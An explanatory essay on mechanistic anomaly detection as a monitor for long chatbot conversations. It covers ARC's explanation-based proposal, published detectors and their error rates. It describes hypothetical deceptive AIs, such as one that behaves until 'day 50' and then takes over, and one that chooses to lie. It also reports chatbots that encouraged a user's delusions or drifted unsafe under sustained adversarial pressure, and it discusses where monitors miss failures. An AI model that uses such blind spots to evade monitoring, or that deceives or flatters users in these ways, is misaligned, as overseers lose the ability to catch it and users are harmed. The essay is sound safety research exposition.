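# Mechanistic anomaly detection in long conversations with language models

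## Why compare a conversation with trusted ones

Mechanistic anomaly detection monitors an AI model through the computation that produces its outputs. An operator collects examples of the model behaving normally, records its internal activity on them, and raises an alarm when a later output seems to come from an unfamiliar process. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. Erik Jenner describes the aim in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* as flagging outputs that an AI produces for "unusual reasons". The method doesn't require anyone to understand those reasons, unlike research that tries to explain a model's workings to people.

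Conversations with language models can now run to hundreds of messages, and some go wrong only after a long stretch in which nothing seemed amiss. The hope is that the model's internal activity will depart from anything in the trusted examples before the first harmful reply, so that an alarm could go off in time without anyone having to predict the particular failure. Most direct tests so far have used open models and short prompts, so the case for long conversations rests partly on inference.

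### What a model computes during a conversation

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers. The numbers a model computes along the way are called its activations.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual picture of how the layers fit together. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. What one layer adds stays unless a later layer removes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands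 in large ones.

Layers also contain attention heads, which move information from the residual stream of an earlier token into that of a later one. Even in a long text, the last token's vector can therefore hold some information from anywhere before it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *False Sense of Security* when they use the vector at a prompt's final token to represent the whole prompt.

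Between turns, a chat model has nothing to go on except the text. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation for Claude, the input for each turn contains all the earlier conversation plus the new message, up to a million tokens on recent models. At turn 40, then, the model works from 40 user messages and 39 of its own replies. If u stands for a user message and r for a reply, the conversation state at that point is

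a₄₀ = A(u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, …, u₃₉, r₃₉, u₄₀),

where A means running the model and recording its activations. Two people who type the same fortieth message after different histories leave the model in different states, and a filter that looks only at the latest message can't tell them apart.

Some products, however, don't always keep the whole conversation in the context window. Chat apps may drop the oldest messages as the window fills, and Anthropic offers a feature that replaces early turns with a summary. The state then depends on the text that remains. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count rises, an effect called "context rot", so length alone changes how a model performs, even in a harmless conversation.

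### Failures that short tests miss

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as the back-and-forth grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, after many messages over a long period, give an answer that goes against the safeguards. The post does not quantify this decline, but OpenAI has little reason to invent a fault in its own product.

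OpenAI has since worked on the fault, and its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that new training improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. OpenAI designed these tests to be hard and didn't publish the underlying rates, so it's difficult to know how often the updated model still fails. The company still describes risk that only becomes clear over time as a "difficult, long-term challenge".

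Microsoft had met a milder version of the problem in February 2023, and that episode better shows how a failure can go unnoticed before launch. Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, its Bing chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its designed tone. It then limited sessions to five turns. Only about 1% of chats had run to 50 or more messages, according to *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, and Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* that such long and intricate sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing". The cap eliminated long conversations, which is hardly an option for products that people now buy partly for their million-token context windows.

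Some failures late in a conversation are of known kinds. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Steven Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of transcripts in which ChatGPT encouraged a user, Allan Brooks, for nearly a month in delusions of saving the world. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. At least in that conversation, a detector of known problems would have had many to detect.

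In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured the decline under deliberately hostile conditions. They tested three open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B) on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons construction. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pressing for the harmful answer, and the safety classifier Llama Guard labelled every message safe or unsafe. For the shorter conversations, they generated two candidate messages at every step and followed all 2,048 resulting paths, with ten random seeds for each model and request. For the longer ones, they sampled 2,500 conversations per model and request.

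Depending on the model and the request, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe. The range fell to 38% to 61% by the sixth reply (depth 11, counting messages from both sides) and 15% to 44% by the fifty-first (depth 101). A test that stopped after one reply would not have shown this decline.

In the long runs, Llama Guard rated a growing share of the simulated user's messages as safe while the model's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and concessions, which are still in the transcript, make further compliance more likely. If they're right, the problem is in the accumulated conversation state, which is what an activation monitor measures. But Llama Guard may instead have missed messages that seem innocent alone and pursue the harmful aim by referring back to earlier ones. The study also depends on two prompts and one automatic judge, and its simulated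 user was a relentless adversary, unlike most real users.

### Supervised probes and anomaly detectors

The common way to monitor activations is with a supervised probe. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the method they used at Google DeepMind. They run the model on texts labelled harmful or harmless, record the activations at a middle layer, and train a small classifier to predict the label from them. In use, a probe output above a chosen threshold triggers a protective step. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation.

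A probe can only learn from the failures in its training data, and it may learn the wrong thing from them. Wang and colleagues trained probes on seven open models, each time with one set of harmful prompts and one set of ordinary instructions. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same sets exceeded 98%. On harmful prompts from two unseen collections, the probes detected only 0% to 31% of those in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of those in AdvBench. The researchers also had harmful prompts rewritten as harmless ones, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", and probes still labelled most of the rewrites as malicious. This suggests that the probes did poorly on the unseen collections because they had learned the phrasing of the training prompts rather than their meaning.

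Those probes were trained on narrow data, and better ones exist. Kramár and colleagues found that varied training data and a redesigned classifier help a good deal. But they found that probes trained on short texts generalise badly to long ones, and they say their work does not fully solve the shift to multi-turn conversations.

An anomaly detector does not need examples of failure. Jenner describes the task in terms of a function to monitor, in practice a neural network, and two kinds of input. The network's behaviour on trusted inputs is assumed to be normal, while untrusted inputs may be normal or anomalous. The person building the detector has a set of trusted inputs, called the trusted set, and perhaps some unlabelled untrusted ones. Jenner points out that with labels this would be an ordinary supervised learning problem. For each new case, the detector computes an anomaly score, which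 measures how much the model's activations differ from those on the trusted set.

Comparing a conversation with trusted ones is attractive when nobody has seen the failure yet. Microsoft could hardly have trained a probe on Bing's failures late in a session before launch, since its testers didn't normally produce sessions of that kind, but it could have collected plenty of ordinary chats. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that new attacks and new categories of harm keep appearing after developers have finalised their labelled data, and that a detector fitted only to safe data isn't biased towards any particular category.

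However, such a detector measures unfamiliarity, and many unfamiliar things are fine. A user who switches to Welsh or pastes in a 300-page contract might put the model in a state unlike any in the trusted set, even though nothing is wrong. This harmless novelty is the main reason to worry about false alarms.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Suppose a detector gives each of 14 conversations an anomaly score. The ten harmless ones score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 13. The four that went bad score 9, 11, 12 and 14. The operator picks a threshold, and any conversation that scores above it sets off an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations above the threshold, and the catch rate is the share of bad ones above it.

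| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| 10.5 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 13.5 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

Researchers often report the AUROC, a single figure that doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Here the bad conversation scores higher in 36 of the 4 × 10 = 40 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The rates in the table are per conversation. A detector that scores every turn also has a per-turn false-alarm rate, which can be very different from the per-conversation rate because a 40-turn conversation has 40 chances for a false alarm.

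A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most unsafe cases at a low false-alarm rate. Chen and colleagues tested six models, including Llama 3 8B, on which a supervised probe reached an AUROC of 0.972 and caught 90.5% of unsafe cases at a 5% false-alarm rate. Their best anomaly detector for that model reached an AUROC of 0.937 but caught only 45.7% at the same false-alarm rate. The detector was fitted to safe data alone, while the probe also learned from labelled unsafe examples, and Chen and colleagues treat the probe's performance as a ceiling. The detector did worse still when they included two kinds of harmless text that were absent from its training data, with an AUROC of only 0.712.

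For anyone who runs a chat service, the usefulness of such a detector depends on whether it raises the alarm before the harm occurs and how many harmless conversations it flags for each harmful one it catches.

Lead time is the number of turns between an alarm and the first harmful reply. Chen and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the model's finished reply, so they did not test lead time. Some conversations may allow very little of it. Salmani and Lewis saw safety begin to decline around depth 3 or 4, and depth 3 is only the model's second reply. A slow drift in the model's persona over days or weeks of chat would leave far more time for a warning.

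The number of false alarms per catch depends heavily on how rare the harm is, and OpenAI describes the cases that need extra caution as much rarer than the hundreds of millions of safe interactions that people have with ChatGPT every day. If a fraction p of conversations goes bad, then

harmless conversations flagged per harmful one caught = (false-alarm rate × (1 − p)) ÷ (catch rate × p).

If p is one in a thousand, a value chosen only for illustration, the middle row of the table gives (0.10 × 0.999) ÷ (0.75 × 0.001), or about 133 harmless conversations flagged for every harmful one caught. If the Llama 3 results for single replies also held for whole conversations, the anomaly detector would flag about 109 harmless conversations for every harmful one caught, and the supervised probe about 55.

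## What counts as an unfamiliar mechanism

Two replies can match word for word and still come from different processes inside the model. To flag one and pass the other, a monitor needs a standard for when two processes count as the same. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed one based on explanations, which Christiano set out in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of learning what a model knows internally but doesn't reveal. Under the proposal, an algorithm finds the normal reason for a regular behaviour on trusted data, and a monitor then tests whether that reason still explains the behaviour in a new case.

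### The diamond in the vault

Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault, with several cameras and a model that is very good at predicting what they will show over the next hour. In every trusted example, the diamond appears to stay in the vault and does stay there. The model's predictions follow a specific pattern. Millions of predicted pixels form the image of a diamond, the views from different angles agree, and the diamond's position barely changes. This pattern would almost never arise by chance, so it should have an explanation.

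One explanation of the pattern is that developers trained the model to match reality. Christiano sets this aside because, after training, the model's behaviour depends only on its inputs and its weights (the numbers it learned in training). He wants an explanation of how those weights turn those inputs into the pattern. For a model that simulates physics, the explanation might be roughly that the diamond's atoms keep a stable arrangement and light reflects off them in the same way from one moment to the next, so the picture stays the same.

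Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same because the fake is a good copy, not because the diamond's atoms kept a stable arrangement, so the normal explanation fails. It also fails if the robber feeds the cameras a false picture, since the cameras no longer capture light from the vault. The monitor flags both cases, even if nobody listed these tricks in advance.

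f(x) is a number that measures some property of the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts a safe diamond. E[f] is the average of f over the trusted set. For a new input x*, the test measures how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] the normal reasons can explain.

Most behaviours have several reasons, and the trusted set may contain a few bad ones. Suppose a chatbot often tells users that their budgets add up. In 99.95% of the trusted cases it has checked the sums, and in 0.05% it has simply agreed with the user. The operator doesn't know these figures but is confident that bad reasons account for at most a share ε of the cases, say 0.1%. Any list of reasons that covers at least 99.9% of the cases might then be the full list of good ones. Checking the sums covers 99.95%, so it could be the full list by itself. That list would not explain a new reply that came from simple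 agreement, and under Christiano's rule one such failure is enough to raise an alarm.

The rule is cautious, so it can flag good replies too. If the chatbot had 2,000 equally common good reasons, each would cover 0.05% of the behaviour, and a qualifying collection could leave out any one of them, so every reply would set off an alarm. Christiano thinks this kind of error can be managed, for example by making ε small enough.

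### Comparing processes without understanding them

Christiano's test depends on a theory of explanation that ARC has not completed. Erik Jenner, who works on the problem experimentally, defines the task without such a theory, as sorting untrusted inputs into normal and anomalous ones. The classification depends on which function the detector monitors, so the same conversation could be normal for one model and anomalous for another, or normal for a model as a whole and anomalous for one part of it.

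The vault example in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, 2024) shows why researchers can detect an unfamiliar mechanism without understanding it. Suppose they map which parts of a network produce its output when nobody has tampered with the cameras. They find a set of connected parts that accounts for the output, and other parts that never seem to matter. If one of those other parts has a large effect on the output for a new input, the researchers can see that their map no longer covers what the network is doing, even if they have no idea what that part represents. The comparison would work just as well if nothing on the map were labeled with its meaning, such as "this part tracks the diamond".

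Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare processes in another way that needs no labels. They make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how its error changes on trusted examples and on the new case. If the errors rise and fall together, the model probably uses the same mechanism for both. If they don't, the trusted examples don't explain the new output.

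Even with these approaches, "anomalous" has no agreed formal definition, and Jenner thinks finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. In the meantime, researchers use cases where the difference in mechanism is intuitively clear. ARC suggests, for example, a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model could write the same sentence because it lacks the correct answer, or because it has the answer but is portraying a character who doesn't know it.

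### Unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms

A conversation can be unusual because of what the user has typed or because of how the model processes it. In the table, we assume that the model checked the sums in every trusted conversation about budgets.

| | Familiar mechanism | Unfamiliar mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A user insists that a household budget adds up, as many trusted users did. The model checks the sums and agrees. | A user insists on the same thing in much the same words. The model agrees without checking. |
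| Unfamiliar input | A user pastes in a national budget, with figures far larger than any in the trusted set. The model adds them in the usual way. | After 200 messages of an elaborate role play, a user asks for the total of a budget. The model replies in character and makes up a number. |

A mechanistic anomaly detector should flag both conversations in the right-hand column and neither in the left. But most practical detectors measure how far the model's activations are from those on the trusted set, and activations reflect the input as well as the processing. Such a detector will probably be right about the household budget with checked sums and about the role play, where both the input and the processing are unfamiliar.

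A detector that measures distance in the residual stream may wrongly flag a national budget even when the model adds the figures as it always does. The size of the figures, the vocabulary and the length of the document all affect the residual stream, so they can all increase the distance.

A detector that measures distance from the trusted average may miss the household budget that the model approved without checking, because a change of mechanism can be small compared with ordinary variation. Suppose the activations have 4,000 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1 on the trusted set. The squared distance from the average is then about 4,000 for a typical trusted conversation, give or take 89. If skipping the check moves a single dimension by five standard deviations, that adds only about 25, well within the normal variation. A detector that measured only that dimension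 would easily flag the change, but its designer would have to know which dimension to measure.

None of the cells is harmful by definition, since a model may use an unfamiliar process to give an excellent answer. Jenner accepts that some flagged cases will be fine and hopes that, with the right notion of unusual reasons, all the bad ones will be flagged.

### Harm from a familiar cause

The hope that harmful behavior will involve an unfamiliar mechanism fails if a model can do harm for the same reasons that make it behave well. Daniel Filan (2023), interviewing Xu for the podcast AXRP, described an AI that plans from the start to play nice until day 50 and then take over. Because the AI consults the same plan every day, it is unclear why day 50 would be an anomaly.

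Xu replied that any explanation of the AI's good behaviour in training has to include the fact that the check "is it before day 50?" was always true. On day 50 the check is false, so the explanation no longer holds, and a monitor could raise an alarm without anyone knowing what the AI was about to do. Christiano gave a similar answer when Vikrant Varma, a reader of the 2022 post, objected that deceptive reasoning might already lie behind the trusted outputs. If a model always decides to tell the truth on the trusted set, an explanation can treat that decision as a constant and still account for all the outputs there, but it fails on the first input where the model decides to lie.

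This reply works well for failures that depend on a switch, but less well for a tendency that operates all the time. ChatGPT may have encouraged Allan Brooks's delusions through the same inclination to agree that makes it pleasant to chat with about holiday plans. That is a guess, but if it's right, ordinary trusted chats contain the same inclination at many strengths, and nothing that is constant across those chats changes when agreement becomes dangerous.

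Treating every changed constant as an anomaly also causes false alarms, as Xu acknowledged. If all the trusted examples date from before 2024, this rule flags the first conversation in 2024. If no trusted conversation goes beyond 30 turns, it flags turn 31.

### New situations that need new processing

A new date hardly changes what a model has to do, but some new situations legitimately require new reasoning. If the trusted set contains no robberies, an AI that stops a robber with a clever defence keeps the diamond safe for a reason that never applied before. A monitor might flag this as readily as it would flag tampering with the cameras. Christiano describes such false alarms as much more severe than those caused by the choice of ε. Another reader of the post, Vaniver, thought they would arise in the typical important case. For example, if no drug has ever cured a particular cancer, nobody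 can check that a new one cures it for the normal reason.

Christiano answered that the test should apply to only part of the chain of causes. The patient should look healthy on camera for the normal reason, that they are healthy, but they may be healthy for any reason. To separate these two parts of the chain, he suggested using at least two signals, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. On trusted data, the signals agree because the diamond is there. That is still why they agree when a clever defence has protected the diamond, but a robber who tampers with the signals has to fake each one separately, so the diamond's presence no longer explains their agreement.

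A chat has no obvious equivalent of the camera and the pressure plate. A developer might compare the user's thanks with a later check on whether the advice was sound. A detector that scores the model's activations as a whole doesn't separate these two signals, and it may flag new reasoning that leads to a good answer.

Xu also hoped that many new situations would not need new mechanisms. An AI journalist covering its first coup can still describe what its cameras show, as it always has, and should set off an alarm only if it starts making things up. Filan was sceptical, because a military command facing its first mutiny and a person learning chess both have to think about problems they have never considered. One can describe their reasoning abstractly enough that it counts as the same as before, but then "wait until you can take over" might count as the same too. Xu called this "an extremely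 valid objection". The definition of a mechanism has to be coarse enough that harmless novelty doesn't constantly set off alarms, but fine enough that a takeover does.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, expected the false alarms to be constant, occurring whenever a robber used a slightly different type of drill. Colleagues thought only more outlandish events would cause them. Matolcsi doubted that the disagreement had a clear meaning, because nobody had a working algorithm.

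A more modest answer is to accept the false alarms. Xu described a process in which people inspect whatever the monitor flags and add it to the list of approved mechanisms if it is fine. This is reasonable where conditions change slowly and reviewers have time to decide. It could work for a chat service only if there were few enough alarms for people to read and reviewers could recognise a conversation going wrong before it produced anything harmful.

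### Whether anyone can find the explanations

ARC's plan also requires explanations good enough to check new cases against. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes the search for these explanations as the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

Matolcsi's main doubt is about which facts such an explanation may take for granted. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and there is no deeper reason inside the network. A workable theory has to accept some brute facts like this one. But if it may also accept "the model behaves well when asked" as a brute fact, it explains nothing that matters for safety. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts a theory may accept.

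Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now separates facts about the data from facts about the computation. The theory may assume simple facts about the data, but it has to explain all facts about the computation. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple because it takes very few numbers to represent. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it would not qualify. This rule is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticised, but it also commits ARC to explaining far more, and Christiano acknowledges that the programme now looks much more ambitious.

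Even with an explanation, a monitor might be unable to tell two mechanisms apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. A number n passes the test for a smaller whole number a if dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a. Every prime passes for every choice of a. So does 561, although it equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes by coincidence, because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. Someone who knew only the Fermat test could not tell whether a number passed because it was prime or because of this coincidence.

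Mathematicians have better tests for primes, and every pair of clearly distinct mechanisms that Christiano knew of could be told apart efficiently. He still thought there was only about a 20% chance that some general principle of this kind is true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

Progress since then has mostly been on other parts of the plan. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's Michael Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient that is "mostly on the back burner". According to Winer, many colleagues remain optimistic, but nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. In 2023, Xu had told Filan that the most likely outcome was "we just get nothing".

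The detectors researchers have tested on language models don't depend on ARC's success. Many skip the explanation and compare activations directly. Keenan and colleagues, whose own method avoids activations, point out that this assumes an anomalous mechanism leaves a detectable pattern in the activations. They also note that attackers can craft inputs that cause harmful behaviour while the activations look normal. Without a theory that links mechanisms to activations, researchers have to test this assumption one type of failure at a time.

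### Why safe examples cannot settle the catch rate

A large trusted set can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose an operator scores 9,999 trusted conversations and sets the threshold at the highest score. If the next harmless conversation comes from the same distribution, it is as likely as any other to have the highest of the 10,000 scores, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 10,000. Xu gave Filan a rougher version of this estimate, a false-alarm rate of about one over the size of the trusted set. The guarantee fails if the new conversation comes from a different distribution. For example, an operator would learn little from 10,000 short chats about how often a detector will flag harmless long ones.

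The catch rate depends on how harmful conversations score, and the trusted set contains no harmful conversations. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.64 then gives a false-alarm rate of 5% per conversation. If harmful scores follow a bell curve with an average of 3 and the same standard deviation, the detector catches 91% of harmful conversations. If their average is 0.5, it catches 13%. If their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 0.5, harmful conversations tend to look more typical than harmless ones, and the detector catches about 1 in 2,000. Flagging 5% of conversations at random would catch 1 in 20. Because the trusted data and the threshold are the same in all three cases, adding more safe examples would make the false-alarm rate more precise but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about the catch rate.

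Ideally, a detector would rank each conversation state by how common it is among harmful conversations relative to harmless ones. With data from harmless conversations alone, it can estimate only how common each state is among them. Ranking states by their rarity among harmless conversations gives the ideal order if harmful conversations are spread evenly over all possible states, but there's no particular reason to expect that. For example, harmful conversations in which the model agrees too readily would be close to ordinary friendly chats.

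Measuring a detector's catch rate requires testing it on harmful examples. Even then, a rate measured on planted failures or blunt harmful requests may not hold for a conversation that goes wrong gradually.

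## How detectors turn activations into a score

Most detectors for language models follow the same steps. The operator chooses a layer and a token position, records activations there on the trusted set, builds a statistical description of normal activity from them, scores each new case by how badly it fits that description, and sets a threshold. Published detectors differ mainly in how they describe normal activity, which determines the kinds of unfamiliar processing they can detect.

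### Choosing what to record

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so it computes 32 versions of the residual stream for every token. Chen and colleagues recorded layer 25 because they reasoned that features relevant to safety have emerged by that depth, while the stream hasn't yet narrowed towards the choice of the next token. They did not adjust the layer to improve their results. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, tried all 24 layers of six small models and kept whichever layer best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. An operator who wants to catch unforeseen failures has no examples of them to use in choosing a layer this way, although in this study the AUROC differed by less than 0.08 between the best and worst layers. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, read every layer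 instead, because they found that different attacks show up at different depths.

Chen and colleagues fitted their detectors to a trusted set of about 165,000 examples, while Min and colleagues and Llorente-Saguer used 200. The set's content matters as much as its size. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built a detector that flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili until they added 20 such conversations to the trusted data.

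Some methods also use a batch of unlabelled new cases before scoring them, so they can look for a group that differs from the trusted cases. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) calls this the offline setting. In the online setting, the operator has only the trusted set. An alarm in a live conversation has to work online to catch a failure the first time it happens.

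### Distance in units of normal variation

The usual score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case is from the trusted average relative to the normal variation in that direction. For example, a model might have two features that both average zero on the trusted set, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A case at (2, 0) is two standard deviations from the average and scores 2. A case at (0, 1) is ten standard deviations from the average and scores 10, although it is half as far away in plain distance.

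For any number of features, the formula is

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

Here x is the new activation vector and μ is the trusted average. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table containing each feature's variance and a measure of how each pair of features varies together.

The pairs matter because a combination can be unusual even when each part is ordinary. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.9, so they normally rise and fall together. A case at (1.5, 1.5) scores about 1.5, while a case at (1.5, −1.5) scores about 6.7.

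### Why 200 examples are too few

The residual stream of Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so its covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Two hundred trusted examples provide only about 819,000 numbers for estimating them.

Another problem is that 200 points extend in at most 199 directions from their average, just as three points always lie in a plane. In the other 3,897 directions, the measured variance is exactly zero. The Mahalanobis formula divides by this variance, so a new case that differed even slightly in one of those directions would get an infinite anomaly score. *Covariance matrix estimation in the singular case using regularized Cholesky factor* (2025) calls a correction mandatory in this situation, and advisable even when examples slightly outnumber dimensions.

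The standard correction is shrinkage, which mixes the measured matrix S with a much simpler one:

Σ̂ = (1 − λ)S + λmI.

Here, I is the identity matrix, m is the average of the measured variances, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. According to *Covariance Estimation* (2012), the measured matrix is right on average but unstable with few examples, while the identity matrix has very little estimation error but can badly misrepresent the structure of the data. Mixing them limits both problems. For example, if two features have measured variances of 4 and 0, their average is 2, and a λ of 0.1 changes the variances to 3.8 and 0.2. A deviation of 1 in the second feature then scores about 2.2 instead of infinity.

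Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published a formula in 2004 that uses the data to set the amount of shrinkage. In *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices* (2012), they found that this simple mixture captures most of the possible improvement when dimensions greatly outnumber examples.

However, shrinkage can't supply missing information. *Dependency-Aware Shrinkage Priors for High Dimensional Regression* (2025) explains that shrinkage keeps the measured matrix's main directions of variation and only pulls the variances along them towards a common value. The 3,897 unobserved directions all get the same small variance. Activations may vary a good deal along some of these directions in harmless conversations longer than the trusted ones, but the detector can't identify which.

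### Several kinds of normal conversation

A single average is a poor summary of a trusted set that mixes very different conversations. Suppose a feature averages −5 on requests for code and 5 on requests for recipes, with equal numbers of each and a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The overall average is 0 and the overall standard deviation is about 5.1. The Mahalanobis distance is therefore lowest at 0, where there are no trusted conversations.

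A Gaussian mixture describes the trusted set as several bell curves added together:

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ), with the score s(x) = −log p(x).

N is the bell curve for group k, and πₖ is that group's share of the trusted set. In the example, a case at 5 scores 1.6 and a case at 0 scores 13.4. Chen and colleagues fitted mixtures without modeling correlations within each group, so they had far fewer quantities to estimate.

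A nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the groups. The version in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), which was designed for images, divides each activation vector by its length to get a vector z, then measures the distance to the k-th closest trusted example:

s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

With k = 10, for instance, one bad conversation in the trusted set can't make everything around it look normal. The operator has to store all the trusted activations and search them for each new case. Johnston and colleagues also tried a related score, the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a case with the density around its neighbours, so a distance that is ordinary in a sparse region can be suspicious beside a tight cluster.

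### Sparse-autoencoder features

Models appear to represent more concepts than the residual stream has dimensions, so a single activation rarely corresponds to a single concept. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that tries to separate them. Its encoder turns an activation vector a into a longer list of feature values z, and its decoder tries to rebuild a from that list:

z = ReLU(W_E a + b_E) and â = W_D z + b_D.

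ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to minimise the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises feature values above zero, so most features stay at zero for any given input. For some of the models Chen and colleagues studied, the autoencoder turns 4,096 activations into 16,384 features, of which about 100 are active at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses another design, which keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Ideally, each feature then stands for one concept.

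Johnston and colleagues scored these features in two ways. One is a Mahalanobis distance that treats the features as independent. The other is a count of never-seen features:

s(x) = the number of features that are active on x and were never active on the trusted set.

A detector can score a response by how strongly it activates features that were never active in the trusted set. A reviewer can then look up the features that caused an alarm, which is harder when the score is a distance. But if the trusted set is small, many harmless features will never have been active in it, so an ordinary question about beekeeping might score highly.

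Chen and colleagues combined features with clusters in a detector called FreqMask-KM. They sort the trusted examples into 50 to 200 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each example to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats. They also keep a fixed set M of the features that are active most often across the whole trusted set, as few as 25 for one model. A new case goes to the nearest cluster centre c, and its score is

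s(x) = Σⱼ |zⱼ(x) − μ_c,ⱼ|, summed over the features j in M,

where μ_c,ⱼ is the average value of feature j in that cluster. If the centre has values of 4, 2 and 0.5 on three kept features, and the new case has 4.5, 0 and 0.5, the score is 0.5 + 2 + 0 = 2.5.

A feature that was never active on the trusted set can't be in M, so it adds nothing to this sum. FreqMask-KM responds when familiar features become stronger or weaker. A conversation that kept all its familiar features and activated several new ones could therefore score low on FreqMask-KM but high on the count of never-seen features, which depends only on new features.

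Chen and colleagues also built a detector called LearnedMask-LoRA, which adapts the autoencoder slightly to each cluster and uses the rebuilding error ‖a − â‖ as its score. A large error means that the features that are enough to rebuild activations from trusted conversations in that cluster aren't enough for the new conversation. This resembles Christiano's test of whether the normal reasons still explain a case, except that the thing to be explained is a vector of activations rather than the model's behaviour.

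### Angles and changes between layers

Llorente-Saguer reduces the whole activation vector to one angle in a method called LatentBiopsy. The vector's length tends to grow with depth because each layer adds its output to the stream. Length may also reflect how strongly a concept is present, whereas direction is a better guide to which concept it is. The method finds the direction c in which 200 safe prompts vary most and measures the angle between it and a new activation a:

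θ = arccos(a · c / ‖a‖), where c has length 1.

It then fits a bell curve with average μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ to the angles of the safe prompts. The score is the negative log-likelihood of the new angle. Apart from a constant, this is

s(x) = (θ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²).

Because of the square, an angle that is too wide or too narrow raises the score. This matters because harmful prompts had wider angles than safe ones in one family of models and narrower angles in another.

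Two hundred examples are plenty to estimate the average and spread of a single angle. But many different activations have the same angle to c, so the score doesn't change if the activations shift but keep the same angle.

The method that Min and colleagues propose, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, measures how the residual stream changes from one layer to the next. If h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, then

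δ_ℓ = h_ℓ₊₁ − h_ℓ

is what the following layer added. For each such difference, the method calculates

s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ) / σ_ℓ‖,

where μ_ℓ and σ_ℓ are the trusted average and standard deviation in each dimension. This is a Mahalanobis distance without the correlations. The method converts each s_ℓ into a number of standard deviations above or below that layer's trusted average. This leaves one number per layer, between 28 and 48 in all, and the final score is the Mahalanobis distance of this short list, with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.

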